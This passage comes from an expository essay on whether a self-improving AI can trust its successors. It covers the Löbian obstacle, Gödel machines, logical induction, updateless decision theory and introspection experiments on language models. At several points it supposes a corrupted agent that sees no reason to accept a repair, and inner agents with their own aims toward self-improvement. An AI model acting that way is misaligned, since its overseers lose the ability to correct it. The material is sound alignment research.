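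Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, which gave them good reason to believe that its search was aimed at winning. The argument about A0 is abstract in the same way, because it says "whatever A0 does" instead of naming particular actions. Arbital's rule is to mention a successor's actions only inside quantifiers (expressions such as "for every action").

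The models of goal preservation discussed earlier violate the Vingean principle because they assume the agent knows what each possible successor would do. MIRI makes the same criticism of expected utility maximisation in general. A theory consistent with the principle has to explain why an agent should trust decisions it can't foresee, which for a proof-based agent leads to the soundness schema.

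A more forgiving design runs into the same difficulty. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent with a default policy, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose any action, but it must supply a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and falls back on the default if the proof is invalid. Anyone who believes the axioms can see that this agent never does worse than its default. But the agent can't use the same reasoning about a successor with the same design, because the reasoning relies on the axioms being sound.

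A Gödel machine faces a further problem because its default is to carry on as a Gödel machine. It has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, but it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the unchanged machine might find a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and happen to use it to "prove" that it should adopt the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that its rewrite is an improvement.

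Some rewrites should avoid both problems. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the greatest possible reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly. The machine can give a short proof that it should start pressing, and it may delete its proof searcher to press faster. Nothing beats pressing the lever, so the proof doesn't have to account for what the searcher would otherwise have found. It also doesn't have to rely on the successor's proofs, since the successor won't produce any.

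### Trust that runs out

An agent can prove the soundness schema for a system weaker than its own. Start with a system T, such as ZFC, and let T+1 be T with the soundness schema for T as additional axioms. Adding the soundness schema for T+1 gives T+2, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+2 can use the three-step argument to justify a successor that reasons in T+1, which can use it to justify one that reasons in T. The agent at the bottom can't justify a successor that reasons in T. (ZFC does prove that PA is sound, so this agent could manage another step by giving up most of set theory, but the descent has to end somewhere.)

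Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts at T+7 and can rewrite itself only seven times. The designers could instead give the first agent the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on all at once. It could then build a successor that reasons in T+*n* for any number *n*, even a billion, but once it had chosen *n*, its descendants would have only *n* rewrites left. Logicians can extend the sequence of systems much further, but every descending path through it is finite, so the rewrites would still run out eventually.

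A weaker system proves fewer sentences, but an agent that uses it may still be faster, better informed and better at chess than its parent. Few practical tasks need the full strength of ZFC, let alone T+7. The main problem is that every rewrite uses up logical strength that the agent can't replenish. An agent that wanted to make thousands of small repairs to its updater would have to limit their number, even if each one was obviously safe.

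The agent also needs a reason to trust the top level. Fallenstein and Soares show that all the levels are consistent by assuming there is a "strongly inaccessible cardinal", an infinite size so large that ZFC can't prove one exists. This assumption is standard among set theorists, but the agent didn't derive it from the system whose soundness is in question.

### The button nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can go wrong if it simply trusts a successor that reasons exactly as it does. In their example, an agent wants somebody to press a certain button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

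In the *procrastination paradox*, the agent considers not pressing the button yet. It reasons that its later self will, at the next step, either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way somebody will press it, so there is no need to press it now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

With a deadline, the reasoning would be harmless. The agent at the last step couldn't leave the job to another agent, so it would press the button, and the earlier agents would have been right to expect this. Without a deadline, each agent is confident only because the next one is.

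Giving each agent a different logical system doesn't solve the problem. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the flaw to a sequence of systems in which each proves that the next is sound. The first agent can then rely on whatever the second agent's system proves about the button, the second can rely on the third's, and so on forever. Every system therefore proves that somebody will eventually press the button, but nobody ever does. The systems may still be consistent, because no amount of waiting contradicts the claim that somebody will press it later.

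An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids this paradox because of the Löbian obstacle, as Fallenstein and Soares point out. It can't prove that its later self's arguments are sound, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Any way round the obstacle therefore has to give the agent enough trust to approve good successors, but not so much that it leaves everything to them. A similar paradox affects a system of probabilistic self-trust due to Paul Christiano and colleagues, so the problem isn't limited to formal proof.

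### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes two constructions that keep trust from running out. One uses an infinite sequence of systems, each vouching for the next, so an agent can keep building successors indefinitely. If each system vouches for everything the next one proves, then by the button argument, they all prove something false. Fallenstein later found a sequence in which every system proves only truths, but each vouches for the next one's proofs only for a restricted class of sentences.

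These sentences have the form "for every number *n*, a certain property holds", where a computer could check the property for each *n*. If the environment is computable, one example is "for every *n*, the AI does not destroy the world at any time up to step *n*". "Somebody will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no finite check could refute it.

Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can still express a comparison of total utility under this restriction if later steps count for less and a computer can calculate all the quantities exactly as fractions. The agent adds up the utility of the proposed action up to one cutoff and assumes the best possible utility for every step afterwards. It then checks that this total is at least the default policy's total utility up to a second cutoff. If the proposed action passes for every pair of cutoffs, it is at least as good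 overall as the default policy, because the assumption about later steps matters less and less as the first cutoff moves further out.

Fallenstein also devised the other construction, known as *parametric polymorphism*. In a simple version, the agent's system contains a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and this axiom for every sentence φ:

$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \big(\Box\,\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

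The axiom means that if the system proves something about κ, the same thing is true of κ − 1. Someone outside the system can check that this is safe by counting up from 0. The axiom is trivially true when κ is 0. If everything the system proves is true when κ is 5, then the axiom is true when κ is 6, and the same reasoning works from any number to the next.

Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it has proved that no disaster will happen now or in the next κ steps, and that its successor follows the same rule in the same system. By the axiom, the agent may assume that the successor's guarantee holds with κ − 1 in place of κ, which covers the successor's first step and the κ − 1 steps after it. The agent checks the present step itself, which completes the guarantee it needs. The successor can then justify its own successor in the same way, without moving to a weaker system. Such an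 agent would also press the button, because to wait, it would have to prove that somebody will press it within κ steps, and κ might be 0.

This leaves the agent with a condition that it can never remove, which is that κ is greater than 0. If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom implies that the system is consistent if κ is greater than 0. The system therefore can't prove that κ is greater than 0, because it would then prove its own consistency. Only the designers, from outside the system, can see that κ may stand for any number.

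### A successor that only proves theorems

An agent might require less of its successor. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives the example of a machine that may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems, using the same system S as the machine. The assistant reports that it has proved A.

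The machine still can't act on the report, because without the soundness schema it can't infer A from the fact that S proves A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it has already established that the check will succeed. Sometimes it can't do even that, because the shortest proof of A can be far too long to check when the argument that S proves A is short.

The designers can fix this by changing the rule so that if A permits an action, "S proves A" permits it too. This works because they believe that S is sound, even though the machine can't prove it. But the new rule helps only with an assistant whose reports the machine can use one at a time. An assistant that takes no actions isn't really a successor, because the machine still makes all the decisions.

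The new rule also has gaps. The machine might be able to prove "A is true or S proves A" but not either half. Either half would permit the action, so the whole statement should too, but the rule doesn't cover it. Or the action might require that something hold for every number *n*. The machine might be able to prove that S proves each case, but not the general statement.

Ignoring the words "S proves" wherever they occur would close these gaps, but it would also turn true statements into false ones. For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

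### Settling for a weaker kind of trust

Weaver suggests that the machine should act on sentences that are *assertible*, meaning they have a perfect rational justification. His system has a rule called capture, which allows the step from A to "A is assertible". It has no rule for the reverse step, because accepting one would mean trusting every justification, including those that relied on the rule itself. Weaver also doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not assertible, because justifications that refer to each other may leave the question open.

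With these limits, the system can prove a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible, which closes both gaps. If A is true, it is assertible by capture, and if the system proves A, it is assertible because it is a theorem. So the disjunction is enough to show that A is assertible. Similarly, if the system proves that it proves every case of a general statement, then every case is assertible, and one of Weaver's axioms makes the general statement assertible too.

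The machine cannot infer A from "A is assertible", so the designers have to decide whether assertibility is good enough to act on. Weaver's reason for accepting it is that, if the axioms of the original arithmetical system are true, the enlarged system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The designers have to know from some other source that those axioms are true.

The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows how weak the machine's self-knowledge remains. The system proves that the sentence is false, but it can't prove that nobody could justifiably assert it. It proves only that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be too, and it can't rule out an assertible contradiction.

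Löb's theorem is also a problem for theories of belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads □ as "the agent believes" and points out that the proof above still works if belief has the same three properties and the agent can think about self-referential sentences. In the standard logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction and believes that it never does. By Löb's theorem, it then believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two logics that relax the usual axioms to avoid this result.

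Ahrenbach insists on keeping self-reference, since people can clearly think about self-referential sentences. A logic that also keeps necessitation and distribution has to give up positive introspection, so an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. Another option is to accept Löb's theorem and drop the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent could then be sure that its knowledge was true in particular cases but not in general. Ahrenbach leaves that option to future work because it would need a strong philosophical defence.

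Neither option helps an agent like A1. Designers can choose which principles govern belief, but provability in a system like PA or ZFC has all three properties regardless of what they choose. To use one of these logics, A1 would have to base its decisions on something other than ordinary proof.

### What a proof of soundness would be worth

The Löbian obstacle limits one way of certifying a successor, in which the agent tries to prove that everything the successor proves is true, using the same formal system the successor will use. The agent can still easily check a particular proof. It can also detect faults, because a contradiction in its system would be conclusive evidence that something was wrong.

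The obstacle also does not show that self-improvement is impossible. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present their constructions as partial ways around it. Fallenstein and Soares see "some cause for optimism", but regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. MIRI adds that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a current system that borrows the Gödel machine's name, relies on scores. According to University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), it improves its agents under a fixed evaluator between checkpoints. At checkpoints, it can adopt a new evaluator if that one does better on trusted examples with known answers. It then discards the old evaluator's scores. The agents it evolved to write scientific papers had acceptance rates 1.78 to 1.86 times higher with a panel of AI judges. Löb's theorem doesn't block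 this method, but the method doesn't offer a guarantee about every future rewrite. It depends on the trusted examples being correct and representative.

A proof of soundness would provide less assurance than it seems to, even for an agent that could produce one. If *T* proved its own soundness schema, then by Gödel's theorem *T* would be inconsistent. A proof in *T+1* that *T* is sound doesn't imply that *T+1* is inconsistent, but *T+1* contains all the axioms of *T*. If one of them is false, *T+1* shares the error and still proves that *T* is sound.

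Some of a Gödel machine's axioms describe its hardware, including how each instruction changes its memory. If the chip makes occasional errors that these axioms leave out, the proofs assume a more reliable machine than the real one. The proof checker runs on the same chip, so the same errors may well affect it too. Schmidhuber suggests including hardware errors in the axioms. The machine's theorems would then hold only with a given probability.

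False axioms about the environment can do just as much damage. Suppose the chess agent is a Gödel machine whose axioms include the purchasing agent's belief that inspectors are biased against its choices. This belief has the same effect as double counting, so the ten evenly split test reports again make the agent almost sure that its patch is harmless. From these axioms, it validly proves its target theorem, that installing the patch is the better choice. With a true axiom about the reports, it would have declined the patch.

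The machine may never run into a contradiction that exposes the axiom. Schmidhuber considers it an advantage of probabilistic axioms that a failed prediction needn't cause a contradiction if its probability was below 1, but this can also keep false axioms from being exposed. A long run of reports that matched neither of this axiom's predictions would be very improbable under the axiom but wouldn't refute it, so a machine that waited for a refutation would keep proving that its patches were harmless.

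## Trusting a future self without a proof

An agent that can't prove that its successor is sound might still be 99% sure of it. Löb's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, so an agent that relies on degrees of belief instead of proof may avoid the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this idea to Stuart Armstrong (2013), but notes that he didn't go on to show that any agent would trust its successor.

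### Where Löb's proof breaks down

Armstrong writes □ₐA for "the probability of A is at least 1 − a". In his companion post, *logic in the language of probability*, he justifies treating high probability as similar to provability by presenting ordinary logic as the case in which every probability is 1. The sentence A becomes P(A) = 1, "A implies B" becomes P(B | A) = 1, and inferring B from these two becomes a rule of probability.

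A probabilistic Löb theorem would state that if a system proves □ₐQ → Q, it proves Q, where □ₐQ means that the system assigns Q a probability of at least 1 − a. For example, let a be 0.01 and let Q be "the patch is harmless". A system that could prove "if I am at least 99% sure that the patch is harmless, then it is harmless" would also prove that the patch is harmless, whatever the patch did.

Löb's proof relies on positive introspection, which means that if a system proves A, it also proves that it proves A. Armstrong's probabilistic version allows a small error. If the probability of A is at least 1 − a, the system is almost certain that this probability is at least 1 − a − f, where f can be any positive number, however small.

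That gap stops the proof. Suppose the self-referential sentence L means "if L is at least 99.5% likely, then Q", and that f is 0.001. The argument shows only that if L is at least 99.6% likely, then Q. L is slightly stronger, because it also covers probabilities between 99.5% and 99.6%, so the system can't conclude that L is true.

A theorem can be true even if one proof of it fails, so Armstrong also gives a counterexample, using a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The system can prove that 0 = 1 is false, and therefore that "0 ≠ 1" is more than 99% likely. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 is less than 1% likely. The condition "0 = 1 is at least 99% likely" is then provably false, and a false condition implies anything, so the system proves "if 0 = 1 is at least 99% likely, then 0 = 1". If the probabilistic Löb theorem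 held, the system would also prove 0 = 1, so the theorem fails for every consistent system of this kind.

A high probability that 0 ≠ 1 leaves little probability for 0 = 1. A proof that 0 ≠ 1 gives no similar guarantee, because it rules out a proof that 0 = 1 only if the system is consistent, and the system can't prove its own consistency.

This modest result shows that a system can connect its own high confidence with truth, at least for some sentences, without proving them all. But the system has already refuted the sentence in the counterexample, which makes that case very different from a patch it hasn't yet examined. Armstrong also didn't construct a system that meets his conditions.

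### Probabilities about probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved in 2013 that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that an expressive enough formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is false.

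According to *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, one standard response is a tower of languages, each of which defines truth only for those below it. Another is to leave some sentences neither true nor false, but many sentences of interest then become undefined along with the paradoxes. The 2013 scheme gives every sentence a probability instead, and lets the language refer to these probabilities. For every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*,

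$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1$$

If the system is between 69% and 71% sure of φ, it is certain that its confidence is in that range. The same holds for any narrower range around the true figure, but the system never knows the exact figure.

This limit makes the scheme work. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 30%". A system that gave G a probability of exactly 30%, and knew this, would be certain that G was false, so the probability should have been 0%. If it gave G 29% and knew this, it would be certain that G was true, so the probability should have been 100%. Under the scheme, the probability of G is 30%, but the system is certain only that it lies between 29.99% and 30.01%. It gives a 30% chance to the figure being slightly below 30%, which matches the probability it gives G.

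The proof shows that such probabilities exist but not how to compute them. The scheme also has its own version of the procrastination paradox. An agent can also know its own probabilities without those probabilities being good. The faulty purchasing agent could know that it was 80% sure of supplier A, even though the evidence supported only 20%.

### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about what a program will output. A computer could run the algorithm, but far too slowly for it to be useful.

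Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. A program's output follows logically from its code and its input, and a perfect Bayesian is as sure of every logical consequence as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. But an agent reading its successor's code may not have time to work out what the code will do.

The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. On each day *n*, it sets a price for a share in each sentence, and the share pays $1 if the sentence is true. A theorem-prover gradually reveals which sentences are true. Simple programs called *traders* read the prices and place orders. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of making 10 cents, without knowing what the sentence is about.

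A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. (An efficient trader's computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.)

To find such prices, the algorithm gives each trader a budget, combines more and more of the traders into one, and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. This works because each order must vary continuously with the price. If a trader buys a share at 40 cents and sells it at 60, then at some price in between it does neither. The algorithm finds these prices only approximately, but the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, which adds up to at most a dollar.

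Many good reasoning properties follow from this requirement. For example, prices on related sentences come to match the logical relations between them, often long before anyone can prove the sentences. Liar sentences also cause no trouble. If a sentence for each day *n* means "my price on day *n* is below 80 cents", those prices approach 80 cents as *n* grows.

A logical inductor gains some confidence that its own axioms are consistent. Suppose its theorem-prover uses Peano arithmetic, and that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, and for large enough *n*, the inductor is nearly certain on day *n* that no proof of a contradiction has *f(n)* symbols or fewer. It never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of any length, because the axioms don't settle that question. But an agent that only runs proofs of limited length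 might not need that certainty.

### Trust in later prices

The inductor's trust in its future beliefs is close to van Fraassen's Reflection. Suppose it asks how likely a sentence is, given that it will later be more than 95% sure of it. It will answer at least 95%, or very nearly, even if it currently thinks the sentence unlikely. Garrabrant and colleagues give this rough version:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p) \gtrsim p$$

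Their exact theorem is about a sequence of sentences, one for each day:

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n \cdot \mathbb{E}_n(I_n), \qquad I_n = \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)$$

*n* is today and *f(n)* is a later day. $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. $I_n$ is 0 if the later probability is $p_n$ or less, and rises smoothly to 1 as that probability goes from $p_n$ to $p_n + \delta_n$. The symbol $\gtrsim_n$ means that any shortfall of the left side below the right shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Dividing both sides by $\mathbb{E}_n(I_n)$ gives the rough version.

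The threshold is gradual because of liar sentences, such as "on day *f(n)*, the probability of this sentence will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, so on that condition today's inductor should give it a probability near 0 rather than defer to its later self. A sharp threshold would make the theorem false for such sentences. With a gradual one, the inductor can trust its later beliefs in general and still recognise that they will be wrong about a paradox.

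None of this provides a test for corruption. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if somebody ruins its beliefs on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every probability to zero. Therefore, no finite record of a system's probabilities can show whether it is a logical inductor. Whatever the record of the first thousand days contains, the system qualifies if its later probabilities come from a logical inductor, but not if they are all zero.

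Nobody can compute a general bound on how long an inductor needs before its beliefs become reliable. An auditor could instead read the system's code to check that it implements the algorithm, but this establishes only what the program should output, which may differ from what the machine does.

The self-trust theorem has the same limitation, because $P_{f(n)}$ is the output of a particular program. Suppose a rewrite on day 100 makes the machine count some of its evidence twice. On day 99, the inductor can still trust what the original program *would* conclude on day 101. But by then the machine will be running a different program, whose conclusions the theorem doesn't cover.

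### Choosing what one would have committed to

A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions. A self-modifying agent also has to decide whether to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity, so an indifferent agent counts as trusting. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves, even when it could remove the properties.

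Some familiar ways of making decisions fail this test. In a standard puzzle, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that sees heads and then does what looks best will refuse, since paying can now only cost it money. Before the flip, it would therefore want to rewrite itself as an agent that pays, if it could.

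*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for rewriting. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays. It evaluates its options with its original probabilities, not the ones it would have after seeing the coin.

There are two versions. Let a *policy* π assign an action to every possible observation, let π\* be the agent's own policy, and let *u* be its utility. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, while UDT 1.0 chooses one action *a* for the present observation *o*:

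$$\text{UDT 1.1:}\quad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

$$\text{UDT 1.0:}\quad \pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is its second turn. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is more than two-thirds likely to press red, it expects to earn more by pressing red. Both selves may therefore press red, although they would earn more if both pressed green. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing both presses together.

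Demski and colleagues give a very short proof that UDT 1.1 tiles. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on how it behaves and not on how it arrives at that behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that doesn't but looks the same from outside. If the first has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the second has it pretend to, and then act as the rewired robot would have acted. The two policies are equally good in a fair world, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

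Demski and colleagues recognise that the proof is too easy to be informative. UDT 1.1 makes every decision in one enormous calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. This violates the Vingean principle, since a realistic agent leaves some of its thinking until it reaches the situation. UDT 1.0 defers some thinking in this way, but their first proof for it assumes that the agent has no coordination problems, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

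### Trusting a choice the agent can't foresee

Their Theorem 3 is more ambitious. Suppose a chess agent using UDT 1.0 decides in the morning whether to install a patch. Its opponent may offer a draw in the afternoon, and the patch would force the agent to decline. Under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to install a patch like this, even if it doesn't know how it will reply without one:

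- *Limited Self-Modification*: the patch fixes exactly one response to one other observation. It can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: installing the patch is worth exactly as much as pretending to install it and then declining the draw anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: some morning action and afternoon reply form the best pair. If the agent plans to give "whichever reply belongs to the best pair", it expects to do at least as well as if it had named that pair outright.
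- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the best reply considered by itself is also the one in the best pair. This excludes cases like the red and green buttons.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose its reply by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which reply the rule will select.

The proof compares the patch with the best the agent can do without modifying itself. Let V be expected utility, *x* a morning action that involves no self-modification, and *y* a reply. "Max" means the highest value over all choices of *x*, and of *y* where *y* appears.

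| Expected utility | Reason |
|---|---|
| V(install the patch) | |
| = V(pretend to install it, decline) | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| ≤ max V(*x*, decline) | Pretending is one possible *x* |
| ≤ max V(*x*, *y*) | Declining is one possible *y* |
| ≤ max V(*x*, "the reply in the best pair") | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| = max V(*x*, "the reply that is best by itself") | Action Coordination |
| = max V(*x*) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

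In the last step, the agent is already certain that it will give the reply that is best by itself, so supposing this makes no difference. Installing the patch is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. The agent never had to predict its reply, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle, unlike the easy one.

Demski and colleagues think they can relax the limits on self-modification but not remove them, at least for agents that learn. A permanent change has endless consequences, so an agent can't learn how good such a change is from what it has seen so far.

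### The assumption that nothing has gone wrong

Faith in Joint Argmax is a stronger condition than it looks. Suppose the chess agent values declining the draw at 0.6 and accepting it at 0.5. The condition then requires it to value "whatever reply my calculation favours" at 0.6 or more. But an agent with limited computing power may be unsure how its own calculation will come out. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that it will end up accepting for no good reason, it values the unknown reply at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, and so would rather install the patch.

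Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They think it almost violates the Vingean principle. They also point out that the agent may overestimate its future choices, since the assumption requires only that it not undervalue them. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because the assumption allows the agent to be overconfident but not to doubt itself.

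Knowledge of Decision Procedure causes a more basic problem. It requires the earlier self to be *certain* that the later self will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, using the earlier self's current probabilities and utilities. An audit looks for cases where a rewrite or a hardware fault has made the later self do something else, but the theorem assumes that the agent has already ruled those cases out.

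Suppose the agent instead thinks there is a 10% chance that it will be corrupt by the afternoon. A sound self would decline the draw, leaving a position worth 0.6. A corrupt one would blunder, leaving a position worth 0.1. Without a patch, the afternoon is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. A patch that guarantees the right reply raises this to 0.6, so the agent should install it. The theorem doesn't apply in this case.

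The agent doesn't need to be completely certain that it won't be corrupted. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the agent thinks corruption has probability *c* whatever it does in the morning, the last line of the proof can be off by at most *c*, so a modification can look at most *c* better than leaving things alone. In the example, the advantage is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1. A nearly certain agent therefore has little reason to modify itself. But it still needs a trustworthy estimate of *c*, as Briggs's repair of Reflection did.

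An agent can also be certain and wrong, because the probabilities in the theorem are its own. It can satisfy every assumption even if its later self is badly corrupted, and it will then see no advantage in accepting a repair that fits the theorem's limits. The theorem doesn't require the agent's original probabilities to be accurate either. The purchasing agent that is convinced inspectors are biased against its last choice could satisfy all five assumptions, and its conviction would be as stable as a true belief.

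### Adding limited computing power

Demski and colleagues want to replace the perfect reasoner in their theorem with something like a logical inductor. One difficulty is that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation. A UDT agent that acted on what it would have committed to at the start would be relying on its least informed beliefs.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want with a variation on Omega's game, in which the coin is biased to an unknown degree and the agent sees some practice flips first. If Omega's prediction takes account of those flips, the agent should too, and pay only if it thinks the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over every set of practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips it saw and pay. In general, a UDT agent should learn from what it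 observes unless it has a good reason not to. They would like it to treat the results of further thinking the same way, but they don't yet know how to ensure this.

Demski and colleagues also need to define what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking, and they suggest using the agent's full list of beliefs, which for an inductor is all of its prices that day. But a sentence that lists all of those prices is much longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far, so it has no useful probability for that sentence. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences, which would let the agent treat each day's new prices as evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules and a few others would support a more realistic theorem.

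### Whether anyone needs such theorems

Some critics doubt that the Löbian obstacle matters in practice. People predict their own behaviour well enough without solving it, and programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no method works for every program. These are fair reasons to doubt that self-improvement has to wait for a theory. But both examples concern particular cases, and an agent that plans thousands of rewrites would like a reason to trust successors it can't examine one at a time.

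Demski himself has lost interest in the logical approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and require tricks that look less suspicious. He would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe.

Another researcher has suggested to him that alignment work could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed. In Pu and colleagues' terms, the designers would freeze *U* and let the agent improve everything below it. The system could still become very capable, and its designers might find it easier to argue that it would turn out well. Freezing the top level would also help make Knowledge of Decision Procedure true, at least for that level.

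Demski replied that when designers don't understand the algorithm that training has produced, they can't rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. Studying what the system would eventually converge to isn't enough either, because any interesting system takes too long to converge. The other researcher answered that a good guarantee for the whole system would already imply that its parts were too constrained to start improving themselves, but he agreed that controlling what training produces inside a system is very hard.

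The proposal is a reasonable way to reduce what an agent can damage, but Demski's objection shows that even with a fixed training rule, other things that affect how the agent learns can still change. For example, after Tallam restored his careful agent's character file, most of the shift survived in its memories. The agent would also be unable to repair any fault in a frozen level.

### Best guesses instead of proofs

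Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a way to reason about mathematical claims that might also suit an agent reasoning about its successor. A *heuristic estimator* is a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the claim's probability. Unlike a proof-checker, which gives no verdict on a claim until it receives a valid proof, an estimator always gives a probability and revises it as new arguments come in.

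Its main tool is to treat two things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For example, a number near *N* has roughly a 1/ln *N* chance of being prime. If the primality of *x* is unrelated to that of *x* + 2, there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs of primes below *N* that differ by 2. The known corrections raise this estimate by only about 30%.

The same reasoning can go badly wrong. It predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that the estimator's probability doesn't include the chance that somebody will notice a connection like this. They list six properties a good estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect that a valid argument will sometimes make an estimate worse.

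An agent could apply such an estimator to its own reasoning to judge how often its successor is likely to go wrong, instead of demanding proof that it never will. But the estimator assumes by default that failures are independent, which is risky here. Suppose that one update in ten is faulty and that the checker fails one time in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, 1% of updates will be faulty and go undetected, but if a shared fault causes both, the figure is 10%. The estimator would stay at 1% until someone gave it an argument that the failures were connected, and a corrupt agent may be unable to produce or recognise that argument.

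## What current AI systems can detect about themselves and their updates

Researchers can measure how often a real system notices its own faults. Their experiments test four abilities, and a system may have one without the others. If the purchasing agent were a language model, it might notice an internal state and correctly report that it is 80% sure of supplier A. It might notice an error, such as having miscounted the inspection reports. It might notice that its updater has changed since last quarter. It might also judge whether the new updater is better than the old one. An agent that audits its own updates needs this last ability most, but so far the tests of it mostly measure task performance.

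### Noticing an internal state

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Asking a model about its activations proves little, because models are trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can write similar ones without any access to their own states. Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing the activations himself, so he knew what a correct report would be.

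In one experiment, a researcher recorded a Claude model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He used the difference as the model's representation of dust. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the representation to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it gave a coherent answer, reported a thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could have succeeded by noticing that it was writing about dust and inferring that the thought had been injected.

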